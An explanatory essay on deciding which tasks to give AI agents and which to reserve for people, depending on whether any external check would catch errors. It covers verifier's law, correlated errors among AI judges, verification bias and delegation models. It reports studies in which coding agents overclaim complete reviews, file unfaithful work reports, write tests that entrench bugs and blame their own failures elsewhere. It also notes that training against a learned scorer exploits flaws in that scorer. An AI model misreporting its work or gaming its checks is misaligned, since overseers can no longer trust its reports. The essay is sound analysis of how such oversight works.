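# Which tasks to reserve for humans when no check would catch an error

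## The question and the terms it needs

People who use AI systems at work have to decide which tasks to hand over and which to keep. That decision depends partly on what happens to mistakes. Suppose a programmer leaves a bracket out of new code. The compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, stops and prints the line number, and the programmer fixes the line within a minute. Now suppose a radiologist or an image-reading system marks a scan as normal although it shows an early tumour. Nobody looks at the scan again, because a normal result gives no reason to, so the mistake goes unnoticed until the tumour causes symptoms.

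A simple rule based on this difference is to give AI the tasks that will be checked and reserve the rest for people. When a task is checked, a bad answer usually just means another attempt, but when it isn't, the error does whatever harm it does and nobody learns to trust its source any less. This proposed rule may be wrong. Among other things, it assumes that people can tell beforehand which tasks will be checked and that a person is the safer choice where no check exists, and neither assumption is obvious.

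### Terms

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human direction. To *delegate* a task is to have an agent carry it out, whether or not anyone checks the result. The word is often used more broadly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, delegation also involves assigning authority and responsibility, and so accountability for the outcome. The narrower sense leaves open who is accountable for a mistake. For example, a hospital can delegate the reading of scans and still be liable for all of them.

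The *ground truth* of a task is its correct answer, known independently of the work in question. A biopsy might supply it for the scan. An *external check*, or verifier, is a test, person, system or later event, separate from whoever did the work, that can reveal an error in time to act on it. The compiler is one, and a second radiologist could be another. If a missed tumour makes the patient ill two years later, the illness reveals the error too late to help, so it is not an external check. An *unchecked error* is a mistake that no external check reveals before it does harm.

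A *reserved task* is a task, or part of one, that a person must do or decide, even if an agent could produce an answer. Reserving a task doesn't imply that agents are bad at it. The simple rule is to delegate tasks that have an external check and reserve those that have none.

### The rule in practice

Some people already divide work roughly this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They tended to delegate work whose correctness they could "relatively easily sniff-check" and to keep high-level thinking and design decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

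Checkability was only one of the engineers' reasons for handing over a task. They also handed over throwaway code because little depended on it, and other tasks because they were dull. Over six months, the share of their use of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) that went to designing and planning code rose from 1% to 10%. Designs probably didn't become much easier to check in that time. More plausibly, the models improved and the engineers trusted them more, which would mean the engineers had partly been reserving tasks Claude did badly, whether or not anyone could check them. These are self-reports from inside an AI company, about models that newer ones have since replaced, but the broad division of labour lasted a while longer. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 that Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws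 on, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which they call "contract-first decomposition". A delegator hands over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If verification would be too subjective, resource-intensive or complex, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. If the task is to improve a shop's checkout page, for example, tests can cover the function that adds up the basket, and a script can measure the loading time. But further splitting seems unlikely to make customers' trust in the page testable before launch. The proposal allows a delegator to mark some pieces for human workers, but the paper also lets tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended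 research, go to a highly trusted worker (human or AI) or proceed under resource-intensive oversight. So even a framework built around verification doesn't reserve for humans every task that isn't easy to check.

It also treats reversibility as a separate property of a task. Someone can correct a drafted email before it goes out, but once an agent has sent it, they can only apologise for any mistakes.

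*Checked* and *unchecked* can sound like two boxes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) turns the matter into one of price. On its account a task *i* is safe to automate if and only if

*c*<sub>A</sub>(*i*) < *w* and *c*<sub>H</sub>(*i*) < *B*,

where *c*<sub>A</sub> is what the agent costs, *w* is the human wage it has to beat, *c*<sub>H</sub> is what it costs people to verify the result, and *B* is the most they can afford to spend on verifying. Nothing in the condition requires anyone to understand how the agent reached its answer. A mathematician can accept a proof that checks out, however strange its origin. The paper's warning example is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects. A check on the drug was possible in principle. It wasn't available at the time and price at which people were making the decision.

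### Verifier's law

The way developers train AI systems provides another argument for the rule. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published in July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out that checking an answer and finding one can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but a completed grid is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Some claims are far harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

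From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task, in direct proportion. The reasoning goes through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts, a scorer grades each one, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If a developer can score answers automatically, the developer can train on the task. Wei lists five properties that make this work:

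1. *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. *Fast to verify*: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. *Scalable to verify*: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. *Low noise*: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better, rather than just pass or fail them.

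The last requirement is the least strict. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, only mark answers right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging over many examples still gives a graded score. The diet fails at least the speed requirement, because a trial has to wait for people to age and more computing power can't shorten it.

One can calculate how much the fourth property matters. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) considers a system that makes *N* attempts at a task and keeps the one its verifier rates highest. If the verifier's ratings have a correlation of ρ with true quality, the expected gain over an average attempt is ρ × E[max<sub>*N*</sub>], where E[max<sub>*N*</sub>] is the gain from a perfect verifier, which always picks the best attempt. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore deliver half the possible improvement, and in a simulation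 with 4,096 attempts it delivered 50.2%. The result can be worse when a system is trained against its verifier. The paper cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who trained against a fixed, learned scorer and found that the score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. *Veritas* (2026) describes the same danger in agent training, where the training loop optimises any flaw in the verifier. A task can't enter the loop until somebody writes a verifier for it, and most tasks that developers collect from real-world use arrive without one.

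Wei's distinction between easy and even cases has some experimental support when language models do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately models solved tasks with how accurately they judged solutions. On sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, judging was accurate relative to solving, and adding a verifier brought larger gains. In a separate cluster of tasks, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Factual recall is the clearest example, because a model that can't recall a date can't distinguish a right date from a wrong one either.

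"Law" is still a strong word for this. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI had solved most of them by mid-2025. This supports the view that AI quickly learns to do verifiable tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about how slowly AI improves at other tasks. Wei also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few popular benchmarks could show that this second half of the claim is wrong. Verifiability can also change, because an answer key or a good set of test cases, prepared once, makes every later answer easy to check.

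If Wei is roughly right, training may also have corrected errors least on tasks without checks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in November 2025, calling verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what a neural network can learn to do well (quoted in Willison 2025). In the fuller text that MarketNews reposted, Karpathy suggests that skills no automatic process can score have to come from imitation, which he considers weaker, or from generalisation, meaning that practice on checkable tasks happens to improve the others too. This would give the simple rule a second reason for caution, because an agent would be more likely to make errors on the tasks where they are more likely to go uncaught.

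However, the inference has a gap. Verifier's law concerns checks during training, while the simple rule concerns checks during use, and a task can have one without the other. For example, a hospital may have thousands of old scans with the patients' eventual diagnoses, which is enough to train an agent to read scans, while nobody checks the agent's readings for new patients. The agent could be very well trained and its errors could still go unchecked. The double reason applies only where both kinds of check are missing, as they arguably are for many questions of strategy and research direction.

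### Older ways of dividing the work

Engineers and psychologists were dividing work between people and machines long before agents existed, but they mostly started from a different question, which was who does the task better. The classic text is a report on air traffic control by ten American psychologists, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed and force, routine work, brief storage of information, computation and doing many things at once. Read literally, their list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people, as de Winter and Dodou (2011) put it in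 *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In 1998 a panel of the US National Academies still recommended something close to this for air traffic control, advising that automation should compensate for human vulnerabilities and exploit human strengths.

Fitts and colleagues did not mean their list to be permanent. They compared people with the machines of their day and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Dekker and Woods, whose objections de Winter and Dodou summarise, later rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths, because automating one part of a job changes what people are good and bad at in the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also starts from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely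 replace it. Instead of a choice between person and machine, the model offers a choice of how far to automate each function. For instance, a system might gather and analyse information automatically but leave the decision to a person.

The simple rule can give a different answer from the Fitts list. On a literal reading of the list, an agent that reads scans better than most radiologists should get the job, but the simple rule would withhold it if nobody looks at normal scans again. A clumsy agent that writes code under thorough tests would get the job under the simple rule but not under the list. The older question of whether people or machines do a task better also depends on checks, because somebody has to score both against the ground truth. Where no ground truth is available, the comparison comes down to opinion.

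Fitts and colleagues considered undetected errors, and their conclusion fits poorly with the simple rule. People grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of watching, so the psychologists proposed, as a working principle, that machines should monitor humans and not the other way round. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They were worried about human mistakes that nothing catches. The main objection to the simple rule is a general form of the same worry, that when a person does an unchecked task, the person's errors are unchecked too.

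## What an external check is and how errors escape it

Whether a person or an agent does the work, the simple rule needs some way of telling whether a check on it exists. That is harder than it sounds, because many of the things people rely on as checks could not catch the mistake they are worried about. An external check has to meet four conditions:

1. *It responds to the error in question.* Its result depends on whether the error is there. A spellchecker responds to a misspelt drug name but not to a dose ten times too high.
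2. *It is independent of the worker.* Whatever led the worker into the error does not also lead the check to miss it.
3. *It comes before the harm is irreversible.* A pharmacist who queries the dose at the counter is in time, and a coroner is not.
4. *Someone acts on it.* A warning that lands in an unread inbox changes nothing.

A check can detect some errors but not others, so it applies to particular errors more than to a whole task. A pharmacy that runs only a spellchecker over its prescriptions checks the spelling but not the doses, so there may be no single answer to whether the task is checked.

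It also matters whether anyone carries the check out. Somebody could look again at the result of nearly every task, but often nobody does. Suppose a manager reads half of an agent's reports, spots 80% of the errors in them, and corrects 90% of the spotted errors before the reports go out. The manager then stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the errors, although every report could have been checked and the manager is quite good at checking. The simple rule should use this 36%.

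An accounts department that spot-checks a random 5% of expense claims lets at least 95% of the wrong ones through. But it learns roughly how often claims are wrong, which helps it decide who should keep handling them.

### Five things that might count as checks

An agent's own report of success is the weakest candidate for an external check, because the agent did the work being checked. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 37% of them, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what they supported. In one session, a user asked for a fix to a database with missing tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The external check came when the user restarted the server and got the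 same errors. The agent discovered only after that that its routine was discarding every database command, because each one began with a comment.

Agents that falsely claim a complete review tend to do worse work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. An automatic log of the agent's actions is more useful than its summary, because a checker can compare the two. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this fairly accurately, but it can only establish whether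 the report is honest, and an honest report can still describe a bad design.

Tests written by the agent that wrote the code can miss errors because the agent may base the expected answers on the faulty code. This can happen even though a computer runs the tests and the agent can't explain away a failure. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, describe a Java method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. The faulty version returns "false" when the two are stored as different types of object, even if both contain "abc". A language model that saw this code took the behaviour as intended and wrote a test requiring the answer "false", so the test passes on the faulty code and would fail if someone fixed it.

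In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis collected faulty programs that language models had written, leaving out those with easily exposed faults. Tests that a model generated after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests generated independently of the code caught 25%. In *FeatureArc* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten coding agents build software features in several stages and ran hidden tests on every stage. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the new code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% across all stages. A pass on the agent's own tests was therefore almost no evidence that the code worked.

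Errors can escape a check when nobody acts on its result. In the same experiment, the agent's last test failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on an existing problem. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the agent's changes caused the failure, but the agent had done this first in only 23 of the 321 stages.

Making the test-writer more independent helps catch errors, but the tests can also reject correct code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate test-writing agent is an improvement only if it does not pick up the first agent's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code or its explanation. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what the code was meant to do, then generated tests from the description alone, and these tests found more bugs. In *Built on Broken Assumptions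 (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from the specification (the written statement of what the work must achieve) without seeing any code. Correct code written by people passed these tests in only 30–56% of cases, depending on the model, and people will learn to ignore a check that rejects good work so often.

A customer complaint is independent of the worker, but whether it comes in time depends on the harm. If a shop overcharges someone, it can refund the money and correct the price before other customers pay it. A complaint about a contaminated medicine may come too late for the person complaining but in time for others. Customers also complain only about errors they notice and mind, so an undercharged customer is unlikely to write in.

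The strongest candidate is a computer-checked proof. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an agent writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program confirms that every step follows. This rules out mistakes in the reasoning, whoever made them, but it does not check that the theorem is stated as intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three plausible Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another is false because it leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty. The third is trivially true because it requires only that, for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large, and this can be the same point. Nobody could prove the false version, so someone would probably notice that mistake. A proof of the trivial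 version would pass the checker at once, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and the pass would believe that something had been proved about maxima.

Developers of proving systems know about this. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its agent not to weaken a statement until it becomes provable, and warns that if automation alone can prove the statement, something is probably missing from it. Translation into formal language can even hide an error that the checker would otherwise have caught. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean to check them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the incorrect ones. One common reason was that a wrong step would not compile, so the system quietly corrected it. A person therefore has to confirm that the formal statement says what was meant. This is usually far less work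 than checking the proof, but the proof checker can't do it.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

The remaining candidate is a second AI model, and its value depends almost entirely on its independence. Suppose a worker makes an error in 10% of outputs, and a check catches 80% of errors. Then 10% × 20% = 2% of outputs have an uncaught error. Adding a second check that also catches 80% of errors, independently of the first, lowers the figure to 10% × 20% × 20% = 0.4%. But if the second check misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 2%.

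Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share *m* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss the same error with probability

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2, a correlation of 0 gives the 0.4% above and a correlation of 1 gives the 2%. *Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together, so that one checker misses what another missed.

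Language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

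Agreement on wrong answers is slightly different from a tendency to fail on the same questions, since two wrong answers can differ. Agreement is the more dangerous problem for a checker that answers the question itself and compares the results, because a shared wrong answer looks like confirmation. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options also tempt people, and Kim and colleagues' random baseline does not account for that.

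Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and reached a similar result. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

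On this measure of similarity, zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

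Those models are old now, and one might expect a wider choice of developers to have helped. It doesn't seem to have. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent judges. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

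*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which makes these three judges worth about 1.4. If the correlation of 0.56 carried over to the two checkers in the example, uncaught errors would come to about 1.3% of outputs, slightly closer to the 2% of a useless second check than to the 0.4% of an independent one.

Larger panels run into the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time. People share errors too, though apparently fewer in Kohli's data. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among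 fifteen models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98% of the questions.

Checks can be made more independent, but this can lower their accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the enlarged panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

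Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions or comparisons between two answers, which are quite different from finding a fault in an agent's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), then had that model and others review them. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found 43% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different developer's model found 57%, so more than four errors in ten still escaped. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

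A second model is therefore a check, but usually a weaker one than its accuracy suggests. The only way to find out how much weaker is to test it on cases where someone already knows the correct answer.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The simple rule would be of little use if checking an agent's work generally took as much effort as doing it. Wei's sudoku suggests that it doesn't, and people with a background in computer science often give a more theoretical reason. A computer can quickly verify solutions to problems in a class called NP. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly (the conjecture that P ≠ NP), in which case verifying a solution to them would be easier than finding one.

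John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this shows much less than it seems to. NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture implies only that verifying is easier than solving *among those problems*. Outside that class, verifying can be harder than solving. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

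Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replies that the intuition comes from ordinary experience rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. Christiano also thinks the stopping problem concerns borderline cases. If it is unclear whether a program will stop, the person who requested it can send it back and ask for one that obviously will.

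Wentworth answers that this works less well when somebody is trying to get a bad result accepted. The checker then has to rule out every flaw, because the adversary needs only one that the checker will overlook. He argues that reviewing papers seems easy because nobody expects reviewers to find everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. Christiano responds that hardly anyone would feel competent to write a paper on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad result. It may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one, and other AI systems can search for the holes.

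Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about the evidence. Wentworth says that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to verify, so knowing of few such flaws is little evidence that few exist. Christiano would look for evidence in cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as contests for code with a deliberately hidden fault. Laypeople can usually recognise the fault soon after someone points it out.

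Christiano seems to me to have described most ordinary delegation correctly, and Wentworth the cases that worry people most. → 

Song's reviewers found about half of the errors. That rate is enough when a delegator can reject unclear work and ask again, but far too low when a single missed flaw would be a disaster or the worker may be hiding something. Christiano's argument also depends on people being able to recognise a flaw once someone points it out. They can do this with a security hole, because anyone who doubts it can watch the attack succeed, but often not with a poor choice of research strategy.

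### How errors escape

An error can escape a check for five main reasons: no ground truth exists, the ground truth arrives too late, the specification is wrong, checking takes too many resources, or the feedback is one-sided.

Sometimes there is no ground truth for a check to use. A publisher who takes one of two novels finds out how that one sells, but never how the other would have sold. Fuzzy tasks, on which competent experts may disagree, often have this problem. An AI judge doesn't solve it. As *Pramana* (2026) points out, measuring the judge's accuracy requires known answers, which the judge was supposed to supply. A stronger judge brought in to assess the first would need them too. Kim and colleagues show that when a model's answers are used in place of the truth, the model overrates weaker models because it marks shared mistakes as correct. It also underrates stronger models, because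 it gives them no credit for correctly answering questions it got wrong.

In other cases, people discover the error only after it has done harm. Whether the discovery comes too late depends partly on what people have built on the error by then. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each stage extended the agent's earlier code, and nobody told the agent whether that code worked. The next stage's new features passed their tests 70% of the time after a successful stage and 23% of the time after a failed one. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a feature that worked as a whole. The final tests revealed the failures, and a programmer could still have repaired the code with extra work, but a surgeon who learns of a misdiagnosis after operating cannot undo the operation.

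Even prompt and careful checking misses an error in the specification if the checker relies on that specification. Suppose a shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the manager writes "over £50". The agent builds what the manager wrote, and the tests pass because they follow the same specification. Customers who spend exactly £50 are then charged for delivery. More checkers, however different from one another, would all miss the error if they compared the code with the same sentence. Only someone who knows what the shop wanted, or a customer who complains, would catch it.

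People probably leave checkable work unchecked most often because checking costs too much. If an agent writes 200 reports a day and each takes half an hour to verify, verification takes 100 hours of work a day. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this problem will grow, because the cost of automating a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and on how quickly the world provides feedback. Companies may then find it profitable to use unverified work and leave others to bear some of the risk. The prediction may overestimate the cost of verification, which can fall too. Proof checkers, for example, have made some very long arguments much easier to verify. But the cheapest general substitute for human checking is to have AI check AI, and according to the paper, shared blind spots would then create false confidence. This fits what Hossain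 and colleagues measured.

### One-sided feedback

Feedback is one-sided when it reveals only one kind of mistake. This is easy to overlook because people do carry out a check, and the records look good.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan, and 100 of them are ill. A reader, human or AI, flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors biopsy only the flagged patients, and the biopsy shows whether each one is ill.

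| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hospital's records contain 80 correct flags, 90 false alarms and no misses, although the reader missed 20 ill people. Someone using only the biopsy results would calculate the reader's sensitivity (the share of ill people it flags) as 80 out of 80, or 100%, but it is actually 80%. They would calculate its specificity (the share of healthy people it leaves unflagged) as 0 out of 90, or 0%, but it is actually 90%.

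Suppose another reader, with similar patients, flags only 40 of the ill and 20 of the healthy. This reader misses 60 ill people, three times as many as the first reader. But 67% of its flags are right, compared with 47% for the first reader, and its misses don't appear in its records either. The only sign of a problem is that it finds fewer ill patients. A person or a model in training that learned from this feedback would learn to flag less, because it would be penalized for every false alarm but never for a miss.

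Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct for it in 1983. It arises with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level can rise with prostate cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level is above a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. Researchers have often missed the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

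Begg and Greenes's correction works only if the true condition of at least some unflagged patients is known. Suppose the hospital also takes biopsies from a random 83 of the 830 and finds that two are ill. Scaled up to all 830, that makes 20 misses, so the estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%, which is correct. But the estimate depends on very few cases. The sample would have about a 12% chance of containing no ill patients, in which case the reader would again appear perfect. If it happened to contain four, the estimate would drop to 67%. The biopsies are also ethically difficult to justify, because they carry some risk and most of these patients are healthy.

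In machine learning the same problem is called *selective labels*, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explicitly connects it to verification bias. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Everyone can see the mistake if a released defendant disappears, but nobody finds out if the judge detains someone who would have come back. The hidden mistake here is the overcautious one, whereas in the scan example it was the miss. Similarly, a bank learns which of its borrowers default but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

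This makes it hard to find out whether an agent would do better than a person. If an agent would release some defendants whom judges detained, the records don't show what those defendants would have done if released. Researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom judges released, but judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that never reached the file, so the released defendants may have been less risky than they look on paper. For some kinds of defendant, there may be no similar people whom judges released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of appearing in the data, an assumption that fails when experts all make the same decision about the easy cases.

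Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), partly got around this problem by using differences in how often judges release defendants. The more lenient judges' records contain outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have detained. Researchers can check which of those people an algorithm would have detained and compare the results with the stricter judges' decisions. The method can't be used to assess decisions about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain. A bank can test its refusals more directly by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to find out whether they repay.

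## The decision to delegate as a calculation

Whether to delegate a task depends on how often the agent and the person make errors, how many errors escape a check, how much harm an error does and how much work delegation saves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) combines these factors in one model. A worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, and the institution that employs them bears the consequences.

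### How much checking makes up for a weaker AI

Let *p*<sub>a</sub> be the probability that the AI gets the task right, *p*<sub>w</sub> the probability that the worker does, and φ the detection probability, which here is the chance that the worker notices an error in the AI's output. A delegated task can succeed in two ways. Either the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and then redoes the task correctly. Adding the two probabilities gives

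*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × φ × *p*<sub>w</sub>.

In the paper's default example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. If the worker never notices an error, 65% of delegated tasks succeed. If the worker notices every error and redoes the failed tasks, 91% succeed (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75), which is more than the worker achieves alone.

Somewhere in between, delegation is exactly as accurate as the worker. To find that point, set the expression equal to *p*<sub>w</sub> and solve for φ:

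φ = (*p*<sub>w</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>) / ((1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × *p*<sub>w</sub>).

With the default values this is 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75) = 38%, so the worker can miss most of the AI's errors without losing accuracy by delegating. Since the worker gets only three-quarters of the redone tasks right, noticing 38% of the errors means fixing 29% of them. The manager in the earlier example stopped 36% of an agent's errors, which is more than the 29% needed here.

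For real tasks, 38% is probably too low. The model assumes that the worker still succeeds 75% of the time on tasks the AI got wrong, but hard tasks are often hard for both. If the worker could redo only half of the failed tasks correctly, the break-even point would rise to 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.5) = 57%. If the worker could redo fewer than 29% of them, even catching every error would not be enough. The model also assumes that the worker never rejects a correct answer. If the worker rejected a tenth of the AI's correct answers and redid those tasks with 75% success, about 1.6% of all tasks would go from right to wrong, and the break-even point would rise from 38% to 44%.

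People also may not judge as well when they can see an AI's answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that people's answers shift with how a system presents its output. It cites Bondi and colleagues (2022), who found that people could do better when they knew the AI had passed a case to them but did not see its prediction. So φ may depend on the software's design as well as on the worker.

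Detection also falls when there is more output than people can look at. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper on which parts of jobs AI replaces, gives a simple formula for this:

share checked = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity / human checking needed),

where *m* is the share that a mechanical check can cover at any volume. If *m* is 20% and people have time for half of the rest, 60% of the output gets a check. If the volume doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, the share falls to 40%. Suppose a check catches 70% of the errors in whatever it covers. Overall detection then falls from 42% to 28%, which takes it from just above the 38% break-even point to well below it, although neither the AI nor the checkers got any worse.

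Finally, the comparison includes a check on the AI's work but not on the worker's. If a colleague checked the worker equally well and the worker then tried again, the worker's success rate would be 0.75 + 0.25 × φ × 0.75. With the default values, this is higher than the delegated rate whatever φ is (94% against 91% when the check catches everything). Checked delegation is accurate because of the check and the second attempt. The AI's contribution is to save the worker enough time on the first attempt to do the checking.

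### One clinician's X-rays

Huang and colleagues apply the model to a clinician from Collab-CXR, a dataset of chest X-ray readings made with and without an AI's predictions. The part they use covers 33 clinicians and 324 patient cases, with at least two weeks between sessions. They count a reading as a success only if it matches the experts' labels on all 14 pathologies. In the 38 cases they keep for this clinician, the success rates are:

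| | Success rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.447 | 17 of 38 |
| AI alone | 0.368 | 14 of 38 |
| Clinician with AI | 0.395 | 15 of 38 |

The clinician would have had to detect about 28% of the AI's errors for the pair to match the clinician alone. The clinician is estimated to have detected about 9%. On these figures, seeing the AI's answer made the clinician less accurate, though still slightly more accurate than the AI.

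The estimate is very fragile. The AI was wrong in 24 cases, and a detection probability of 9% means that the clinician noticed about two of these errors and corrected one. Two more correct readings would have brought the pair to break-even. Huang and colleagues also removed the roughly 5% of cases in which checking seemed to do harm, with the clinician overriding a correct AI reading, because their model cannot represent them.

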